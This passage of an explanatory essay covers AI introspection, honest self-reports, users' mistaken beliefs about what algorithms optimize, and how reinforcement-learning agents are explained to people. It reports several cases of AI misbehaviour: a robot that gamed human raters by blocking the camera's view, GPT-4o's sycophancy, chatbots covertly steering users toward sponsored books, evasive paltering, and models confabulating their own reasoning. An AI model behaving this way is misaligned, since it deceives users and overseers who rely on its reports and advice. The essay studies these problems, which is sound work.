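Researchers disagree about whether a model that reads its own output is introspecting at all. The standard example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. The network gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software then picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

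where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one comes up 98% of the time at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Text becomes more varied as the temperature rises, and eventually rather strange. The model has no direct access to the value of T.

Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They first apply it to an account by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro of how it wrote a poem about elephants. The account describes reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. They conclude that the account is not introspective because it is most likely an imitation of how human writers describe their work.

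Comșa and Shanahan accept one case as minimal but real introspection. They asked an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, and the model reasoned from the sentence to its answer, although it didn't always get the answer right.

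*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this standard is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now report correctly that they have a fever, and the fever caused the report, but hardly anyone would call this introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, which means the system must learn about its internal state by a process more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. Their practical reason is that if an outsider could learn as much by reading the same text, the self-report would add nothing to an outside evaluation.

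In their first experiment, they asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge their own temperature. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Three of them also answered "HIGH" more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants. The models were judging how odd the sentence was, which depended a lot on the prompt.

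The second experiment tested whether models could judge the temperature of their own sentences better than other models could. It used sentences from the lowest and highest settings (up to 0.5, and 1.5 or above), and all four models guessed the temperature behind each one from the sentence and a description of the prompt. The models' judgements of their own sentences were no more accurate than other models' guesses, and neither beat chance.

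These results weaken the temperature example more than the lightweight definition, which also requires accuracy, so a model that performs at chance doesn't reliably meet it either. The comparison was slightly uneven, because a model judging its own sentence ran at the temperature in question while the outside guessers ran at zero. The extra randomness may have made some of the self-judgements less accurate. Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about, because it acts on the scores after the network has computed them. A model might have better access to a preference stored in its weights.

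Privileged access is a useful standard for deciding how much weight to give a self-report, but it isn't a test of honesty, because it depends on what outsiders can do. If engineers found an easy way to measure some internal state, a model's report of that state would stop counting as introspection, even though nothing in the model had changed. A model that draws a conclusion about itself from reading its own work, and says so, can be honest. The user should give that conclusion no more weight than they would give a competent stranger who had read the same work.

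### Do people meet this standard?

People often fail to identify the causes of their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers who knew only the outline of an experiment tended to guess the same causes that participants gave. The participants, like the observers, seemed to be applying common beliefs about why people do things.

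In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected photograph before asking participants to explain their choice. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many explained a choice they hadn't made, and a few mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

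These people were honest, since they said what they believed, but they were confabulating. Requiring grounding and privileged access therefore seems to hold machines to a standard that people can't meet when explaining the causes of their own behaviour. Song and colleagues require only that self-reports be more reliable than an outsider's guess, and Nisbett and Wilson's participants often fell short even of that. But people do better on other subjects. Someone with a headache usually knows more about it than an observer does, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of what they are feeling and attending to.

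Human failures, such as shoppers' mistakes about stockings, also don't make an assistant's account of its aims any more reliable. People at least have long experience of one another, so they have some idea which human self-reports to believe. Language models have learned from huge numbers of these reports, so they can produce a convincing one whether or not it is true of them, as Gemini did when it described reading its poem aloud. If anything, the human studies are a reason to be more careful, because the text that models learn from contains many people's confabulations.

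### When "I don't know what I am optimizing" is an honest answer

For many assistants this sentence would be true. A model may have no access to the process that guides its choices, and there may be no single goal to find. Evans and colleagues include openness about the limits of one's knowledge in the broad sense of truthfulness. Developers also ask for this openness. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency, a value in the October version, as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

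An assistant usually knows something about what it was optimized for, even if only from public documents. It might know that its developer trained it to predict text and then to give answers that raters preferred, or that it tends to flatter people. If it knows such things but answers only "I don't know", the user may conclude that nobody knows. That answer is evasive, and if the assistant intends to leave that impression, it is also paltering, which means using a true statement to mislead.

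One of Gemini's answers about temperature comes close to being a good example of an honest statement about oneself. Before Comșa and Shanahan started asking for sample sentences, they told Gemini that it had a temperature setting and asked it to estimate the value. It replied that it had no direct access to the setting, explained how high and low temperatures affect text, and correctly estimated that its own was relatively low. But it cited its "recent responses" as evidence, when the only text it had produced was the first part of that same reply. When they had asked without first telling it about the setting, Gemini had usually denied having a temperature, which was false, and "I can't tell" would have been a better answer.

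The engineer's test for self-descriptions also applies to professed ignorance. A model trained to answer every question about its aims with "I don't know" will give that answer whether or not it has any access to them, so the answer is not evidence either way. Evans and colleagues warn that a developer who wanted a system to lie without being caught could deliberately make it hard to interpret, perhaps so hard that the idea of a belief barely applied to it. The statement "Nobody knows what it is optimizing" might then be true, but the developer would be responsible for that ignorance.

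A user can often expose an evasive answer by asking a narrower question, such as "What did your developer train you to do?" or "What have tests of your behaviour found?" Evans and colleagues suggest asking whether a trusted third party would consider the previous answer misleading. Such follow-ups work only if the assistant answers them truthfully, so they help more when the assistant was careless than when it is determined to deceive.

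## Users who took a system's objective for a different one

Follow-up questions help only users who suspect there is something to ask about. Many people don't, either because they don't know that an algorithm chooses what they see or because they assume its objective matches their own.

### Not knowing that an algorithm was choosing

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. An algorithm used close to 100,000 factors to select which of their friends' posts appeared in each user's News Feed. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something publicly, and to say whether the post would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that the feed left anything out. When these users missed a post, they thought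 they had scrolled too fast or hadn't logged in often enough.

The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with every post by their friends and the other with only the posts Facebook had displayed. Eleven of the 25 learned they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed these friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Others believed a friend had chosen to keep posts from them. "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person," one said. They were right that they saw no posts from these friends, but they attributed this to the friendship because they did not consider that an algorithm might be the reason.

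The study could not show people what score Facebook's ranking was meant to raise, but it could show them what Facebook had hidden and compare its choices with what they wanted. When participants sorted their friends by how often they wanted to see them in their feed, they moved 43% to a different category from the one Facebook's choices implied. They were happier with the choice of individual posts and would have switched only 17% between shown and hidden.

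Some people used Facebook without learning that an algorithm filtered their feed. They were similar to people who knew about it in how long they had been members, how many friends they had and how much the algorithm hid from them. But those who knew had all tried to adjust their feed, and they used Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others. Seven participants managed a Facebook page or group, where they could see how many people each post reached, and all seven knew that Facebook filtered posts. Adjusting their feed may have led people to discover the algorithm, or they may have adjusted it because they already knew.

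Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one said they had started trying to influence what the feed showed them, for example by sorting it by date or by "liking" a friend's posts to keep seeing them. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One had stopped using Facebook because, she wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to."

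People can know that an algorithm exists without knowing how it works. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), a related study of 40 Facebook users, recorded ten "folk theories", or informal explanations of how the feed chose posts, and found that people made plans based on them.

### Assuming that the system shares one's goal

People who know a system was trained can still be wrong about what its training rewarded, even when they supply the reward themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on the judgements of non-experts, who watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agents learned to score well on it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was supposed to grasp an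 object but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

The raters thought they were rewarding the robot for grasping an object, but they were approving any video that looked like a grasp. A hand between the camera and the object earned the same approval as a hand around the object, so the robot could mislead raters without intending to. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. The training objective was still the raters' approval, but the lines made it harder to earn without a grasp.

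A similar problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), said that the company's goal was for ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also introduced a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

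A small change in how rewards are weighted can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.68. Each reward may be sensible by itself, and neither has a term for flattery.

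OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to win approval. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release.

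People can enjoy flattery and still recognize it, so their approval doesn't show what they thought the model was doing. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that people mistake flattery for impartial advice. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the version that treated their actions as justified rated its moral character 9% higher and its competence 8% higher. They also became more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologize or make amends.

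Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the other one. Neither chatbot was objective or fair in the live conversations, because the researchers had told each one which side to take before it received the story. Chatbots also lean towards the user without special instructions. In the version of the study that *Science* published in 2026, 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

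An assistant may even lose users' trust when its developer tells it to put accuracy first. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree even if that made it less accurate, while the fourth had no such instructions. When a test repeatedly challenged their answers, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the uninstructed version 60% and the most agreeable version 9%.

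Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale for trust, they gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.7 and the uninstructed version 4.3. Their ratings of the uninstructed version did not differ significantly from those of either agreeable version. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. Still, an instruction that reduced accuracy under pressure from 60% to 9% did not clearly change how users rated the assistant. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself.

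Users can also miss an aim written into a chatbot's instructions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them. Of the people using a chatbot, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those using the search engine, which is close to the 20% expected if sponsorship made no difference. The great majority noticed no steering, and when the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, detection accuracy fell below 10%. People seem to have mistaken sales talk for advice. Unlike the lander copilot, this chatbot had an explicit aim that it could have reported, but its instructions could also tell it to conceal that aim.

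### Reading intentions into behaviour

People often judge what a system is trying to do by how things turn out for them. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two experiments in which participants searched a series of possibly dangerous buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and said whether the participant needed protective gear, and the participant then decided whether to follow its advice. Putting on the gear took time, but participants who entered a dangerous building without it died in the game.

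The researchers had scripted the robot's sensor readings and recommendations, so two people with the same version received the same good and bad advice. Any difference in their results came from their own decisions. Afterwards, participants rated the robot's benevolence on a seven-point scale, using statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare" and "The robot understands my goals in the mission."

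People who had made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the researchers accounted for its version and how often each person had followed its advice. Each additional correct decision, out of 45, went with a rating about 0.13 points higher in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second. These are correlations, and the researchers had not designed the experiments to test whether success affects ratings. People who paid closer attention to the robot might have both made better decisions and liked it more. But if success does affect such ratings, it might also have influenced the lander players, who landed more often with one copilot and were not told how the two differed.

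Watching a system's actions closely may not help much either, even when it has a single, definite goal. In an experiment reported in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024), 300 people watched computer-controlled players move around a small grid and, after four to eight moves, said which of two goals each player was heading for. When the players took the shortest route or moved as people typically did, participants were right only about 55% to 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

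This is partly because efficient moves often suit both goals. Yu and colleagues model an observer who starts with a probability for each goal and multiplies it by the probability of each observed move, given that goal. Suppose both goals are equally likely at first, and each move has a probability of 0.5 if the player wants the star and 0.4 if it wants the triangle. After four such moves, an ideal observer would put the probability of the star at only 71%. A single move with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would raise it from 50% to 75%.

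The researchers used this model to train players whose goals were easier to read. Each player was rewarded for reaching its goal, with a bonus for moves that would lead the modelled observer to infer that goal. Participants then guessed the players' goals much more accurately, especially when the observer was modelled as expecting players to move like real people rather than along perfect routes. In a later experiment with 400 people, an AI partner that took human guesses about its goal into account cooperated better than partners that did not.

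This training changes what the player does rather than adding an explanation. It depends on the engineer knowing the goal and being able to list the alternatives. A copilot with a bonus for control has no such list, and a bonus for appearing to head for the star could also reward a player whose goal is the triangle. The robot hand had already shown that a system can appear to achieve a goal without achieving it.

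### Which algorithms people can predict

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) propose that people can predict a complex algorithm's behaviour if it meets three criteria. The algorithm must be *available*, meaning that its underlying concept comes readily to mind; *compact*, meaning that people can think of it as one idea; and *aligned*, meaning that it applies the concept as the person would.

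They tested the proposal on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, with no description of how it worked. Participants then practised on pairs of new posts, predicting which the algorithm would rank higher and learning whether they were right. Finally, they made more predictions without feedback. The table gives some of the ranking rules.

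| Posts ranked by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity, as scored by a neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likes, with random noise added | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three criteria and 54% of the time otherwise. They were right 79.6% of the time on the hardest algorithm that met all three, and 61.6% of the time on the easiest that failed at least one. Meeting only one or two criteria had no detectable benefit. Meeting all three multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 6.2, on top of any effects the criteria had separately or in pairs.

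People predicted the toxicity score much better than the count of first-person pronouns, even though the score comes from a large neural network that nobody could follow step by step and a child could do the count. A simple mechanism therefore doesn't guarantee a predictable system. The noisy algorithms are weaker evidence, because even someone who knew the rule would get some of those predictions wrong. The researchers also decided which algorithms met which criteria, and admit that real algorithms lie on a spectrum. They tested no personalized feeds, and each person had only one short session.

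Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and similar counts, 44% believed that it used them. Some participants started with one idea and added another each time a prediction failed, until they had a list such as views, retweets, date and mentions of Trump or Biden. They rarely said how the items combined, which made their theories hard to disprove and nearly useless for prediction. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm's rule correctly or nearly so, and 125 of those 133 had an algorithm that met all three criteria.

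A wrong theory can still predict well. Posts with more likes also had more replies, retweets and views, so participants who thought the algorithm counted replies did well when it actually counted likes. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns made almost perfect predictions by marking down posts that were 15 to 17 days old. As with the coin at the end of the level, their theory would fail on posts in which age and pronouns were no longer correlated.

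### Objectives that match no everyday concept

The three criteria may explain why some of the objectives for goal-agnostic assistants would be hard to convey, though nobody has tested the criteria on such assistants. In the feed experiment, people had to guess the rule from examples. Telling them the rule should help most when it is a single, clear idea they hadn't thought of, like counting pronouns.

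The coding assistant built by Ellis and colleagues may be such a case. Few programmers would guess that its training depended on how predictable the code was. But predictability is a single idea, and a programmer who was told about it could probably guess roughly where the assistant would stop. The guess would be wrong wherever the programmer's judgment of what was predictable differed from that of the language model used to judge the training examples.

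A one-sentence explanation would help less with the lander copilot. Its bonus depends on the spread of ten random continuations, which a player cannot work out while falling. The player would also have to know how that bonus combined with the reward for landing. Popowski and colleagues found that people struggle to understand such combinations even when the parts are as familiar as likes and views.

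The kitchen assistant's objective has a familiar name that doesn't quite fit, which creates a different difficulty. "I increase your influence over what happens" is easy to think of and remember. But a person who heard it would expect the assistant to protect the trip they make to the medicine cabinet every morning without fail, even though that trip adds nothing to the assistant's score at that moment. The name makes the objective available and compact, but not aligned. Compared with no explanation, it could make the user more confident without making them better at predicting the assistant.

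Everyday use may not correct such a mistake for a long time. An assistant trained to please and one trained to be accurate will give similar answers whenever the user is right. The belief "it is trying to help me" then works as well as "it counts replies" did for the feed that counted likes. The user finds out the difference only when the two assistants would answer differently, for example when the user is wrong and doesn't want to be told.

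Popowski and colleagues recommend that designers choose concepts their users already know and test whether people can predict the algorithm before releasing it. This is good advice for a feed, where the designer can often choose what to rank by. It is harder to follow when a system had to learn its objective because nobody could put it into words.

### What the law makes platforms disclose

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems, the algorithms that select or rank what users see. The description must appear in plain language in the terms and conditions and cover the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them directly from the part of the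 site that shows the ranking. The article is about feeds and recommendations, not a chat assistant's objective.

Such a notice could correct the mistake of the 25 Facebook users who didn't know that an algorithm was filtering their friends' posts, if they read it. But the benefits that Eslami and colleagues found came from showing participants posts by their own friends that Facebook had hidden, and having them discuss those posts with a researcher. A paragraph in the terms and conditions is much less vivid and may not have the same effect. A list of parameters also leaves users to work out how several factors combine, which many participants in the feed experiment failed to do.

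Labels at the moment of choice reach more people than terms and conditions do, but they may not change what people do. When Salvi and colleagues labelled the promoted books "Sponsored", the labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Such a label shows customers which product somebody paid to promote, but not that the preceding conversation was also part of the promotion.

Article 27 has a similar gap. It requires platforms to disclose the criteria behind a ranking and the reasons for their importance, but does not expressly require them to name the score that the ranking algorithm was trained to raise. A user could learn from the notice that comments count for more than likes and still not know whether the feed is meant to inform them or to keep them scrolling.

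## Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent to its users

The lander copilot outputs only engine commands, so it can't write a notice about itself. An engineer can still explain the agent by reading the network's estimates, changing its inputs or simulating what it would do next. That explanation is the engineer's account of the agent, even if it is written in the first person.

User studies of such explanations have mainly measured whether people get better at predicting the agent's next action, whether they learn which results it will give up for which others, and whether they feel satisfied. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. For example, a passenger might predict that a car will slow down at every junction without knowing whether it is avoiding crashes or saving fuel.

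Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four measures of how well people understand an agent's reward function. People can describe in their own words how the agent decides, pick the features that matter from a list and weight them, choose the best of several example runs, or demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. The first two measures divide the number of features and rankings that the person's answer shares with the true reward function by the number that appear in either. Suppose a car is rewarded for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane, and speed matters more. Someone who names speed, the right-hand lane and quietness, and whose only ranking puts the lane above speed, shares two items out of five and scores 0.4. A demonstration's score is the reward it earns divided by the most any run could earn.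 Sanneman and Shah planned an experiment with these measures but did not report results.

### How the explanations work

Reward decomposition keeps the parts of the reward separate during training. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used a simple war game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of four objects to attack. It gains points for harming enemies and loses points for harm to friends. The researchers divided these points into six types and trained a network for each, so that

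Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where Q_c is the future reward of type c that the agent expects after action a in state s. The agent takes the action with the highest sum, and the user sees a bar for each type. Suppose attacking a fort promises 90 points for damage to enemies and −20 for damage to friends, while attacking a tank promises 60 and −5. The agent attacks the fort, 70 against 55, and the bars show that it accepted more harm to its friends.

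A saliency map shows which parts of the input affect an estimate. Anderson and colleagues changed one thing at a time, for instance by removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%. They subtracted the new estimate from the old one and coloured objects more brightly when the difference was larger. The map doesn't explain why an object affects the estimate.

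A counterfactual explanation shows what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, or what would have had to be different for it to do so. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) built COViz, a method for explaining a simulated car on a motorway. COViz makes the car take its second-best action, then lets its usual policy drive for a few more steps. The user watches the real car and a red outline of the alternative move apart. The method picks the moments when the agent's estimates of future reward at the ends of the two paths differ most. It works poorly when the car can easily undo the forced action, because the two paths then look almost the same.

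Influence predictors recover some of the information that a single reward estimate discards. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained one alongside the agent for each source of reward, such as a goal or a staircase. Its training target is

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from source c, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. If falling down the stairs costs 1 point and γ is 0.9, the step that causes the fall has an influence of 1, the step before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Because of the absolute value, the predictor treats the fall as a prize and estimates how soon an agent that wanted to fall could manage it. A reward bar would show the penalty that the actual agent expects, which may be close to zero if it always avoids the stairs.

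When a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, the method simulates both routes, compares the average influences along them and turns the result into a sentence. One example includes the words "I fear falling down the stairs". The predictors output only numbers, and the engineers chose to describe them as fear.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have done what the user expected. The method uses a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the present state and an action, and adds a reverse world model, which predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action between them. The user names the action they expected, the world model generates its result, and the reverse model works back to a suitable starting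 state. For example, if the picture shows a kitchen with a stove and the real kitchen has none, the user can guess that the missing stove was the reason the agent acted differently. The reverse model is trained without reward data, so it can show what the agent needed but not what it was rewarded for.

### Predicting the next action

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people with no background in AI. One group saw only the agent's actions, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one saw all three. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received.

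No type of explanation worked best for every decision, and the researchers found no sign that predictions improved with practice in any group. Reward bars seemed to help when the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, which 77% of participants failed to predict. But on three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. On one of these, participants without explanations could simply guess that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some participants with both explanations tried to consider all the information they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

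Alabdulkarim and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They asked 81 people to predict whether an agent would go up or down around some coloured obstacles. They designed the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then gave each group a different explanation or none before two more predictions. Of the people who saw explanations from influence predictors, 85.71% got both predictions right, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation. The advantage over a heat map of expected rewards (63.16%) and over the average expected reward of each route (66.67%) was not statistically significant, as might be expected with about 20 people per group.

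The influence explanation listed the dangerous objects, which gave people the fact they needed for the next prediction. This is sensible, provided the fact is right about the agent. When the researchers combined the predictors to choose actions, the choices matched the agent's 72% of the time, rising to 83% in states where at least one influence was fairly strong. An explanation drawn from these predictors may therefore misdescribe some of the agent's decisions.

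The more recent *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses recorded games to estimate how a change in one quantity, such as the number of barracks, affects another, such as the number of archers. It shows the results as arrows between labelled circles. With these diagrams, eight experienced players answered all eight prediction questions correctly, compared with four out of eight when they had another kind of explanation and could look back through the game. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because the sample was too small for a reliable comparison.

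They also tested the method on a trained Lunar Lander agent, where it predicted the agent's actions 88.7% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests). Zhang and colleagues describe their diagrams as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour, not a record of its internal reasoning. The method also needs experts to choose meaningful quantities in advance. This is easy for the lander, whose state consists of eight readable numbers, but much harder for a system whose important distinctions have no names.

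The wording of a prediction question matters too. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked participants for the agent's next move "according to the explanation", so someone could answer correctly even if the explanation was wrong about the agent.

Singh and colleagues tested a related skill, finding the cause of a failure. Seventy people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee from an invented recipe after the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object. Each participant chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. People who saw pictures from the reverse world model found the cause 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for those who saw only the video and ordinary snapshots. The hardest case was the removal of an object the recipe didn't need, which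 27% of the first group and 3% of the second identified.

The researchers had trained each robot in a single, unchanging environment so that it would fail when something moved. The picture of what the robot expected would therefore have looked much like the kitchen before the change, and comparing it with the real kitchen was partly a matter of spotting what had moved. A robot trained in thousands of kitchens might not have one expected scene to show.

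### Knowing what the agent values

People can predict an attack or find a missing stove without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Anderson and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the agent made decisions, and graded the answers. Of the three groups that saw explanations, only the one that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

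The reward bars also showed that the agent often predicted large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random to explore, and its estimates still reflected those attacks after they had stopped. Eight participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent's actions alone would hardly have revealed it, because the agent avoided attacking friends whenever it could.

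Amitai and colleagues tested more directly whether people understood an agent's priorities. They trained three cars with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. After seeing four moments from a car's driving, participants said which of two rewards counted more for that car. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all the types except plain video.

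| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video of selected moments only | 31% | not tested |
| Counterfactual outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Counterfactual outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped there, but practice can't explain the result of the first. The ranking of the explanations is more trustworthy than the percentages, which are harder to interpret. Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation alone as better than random guessing, but their sample question offers two rewards, so guessing would be right half the time.

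A user who asks a system what it is trying to do wants to know its overall goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether users could identify an agent's goal from explanations. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw a moment from a game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had.

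| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Description and graph of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

A random guess would be right 25% of the time. The graph of expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only that agent's rewards were negative. For the other three goals, people who saw it did little better than guessing. The saliency map led people towards particular wrong answers, and the most popular answer was wrong for every goal, perhaps because the network did not rely on what people thought mattered for that goal.

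People did best with the videos, but they still chose the wrong description almost half the time, even though they had only four short, familiar ones to choose from and one was always true. Someone trying to understand a kitchen assistant trained for effective empowerment has no such list.

### Feeling that one understands

People's ratings are a poor guide to what they have learned. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants rated their understanding of the next-action descriptions and the videos almost equally (3.50 and 3.56 out of 5), even though the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. When people felt very confident about a goal after reading a next-action description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. In the second motorway study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination of videos and bars last, although it had helped them most.

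Fluent text may widen the gap between how well users think they understand an agent and how well they actually do. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted the records of 50 of an agent's games into words and had a language model summarize the agent's strategy. Experts broadly agreed with the summaries. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better than a highlights video for understanding the agent. But people who read the text were not significantly better at matching a summary to the right agent than those who watched the video. On one of the three matching questions, the readers were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

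Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, measured prediction, knowledge of values and satisfaction in the same 121 people. Their method searches for a situation in which the agent would act differently, favouring situations it could reach quickly and reliably from its current one. They compared it with an older method that changes the picture without considering how the agent might reach the new situation. People who saw RACCER's examples predicted the agent's actions correctly 76.19% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw the older method's examples (70.94%). They also found the explanations more useful, detailed and complete.

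The researchers then described a preference, either for keeping costs low or for finishing quickly, and asked participants which of two agents suited it. People who had seen RACCER's examples chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the others 58.62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give 50%. The participants could predict each agent's actions fairly well, and many liked the explanations, but they had learned little about how the agents' aims differed.

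All these studies used games or small simulations. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grids and Atari games.

### Splitting a reward that includes control

The agents in these studies earned rewards for things people can name, such as dots, lanes and forts. The lander copilot's reward has a task part and a bonus for control, so reward decomposition can at least separate the two:

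Q = Q_task + c × Q_control

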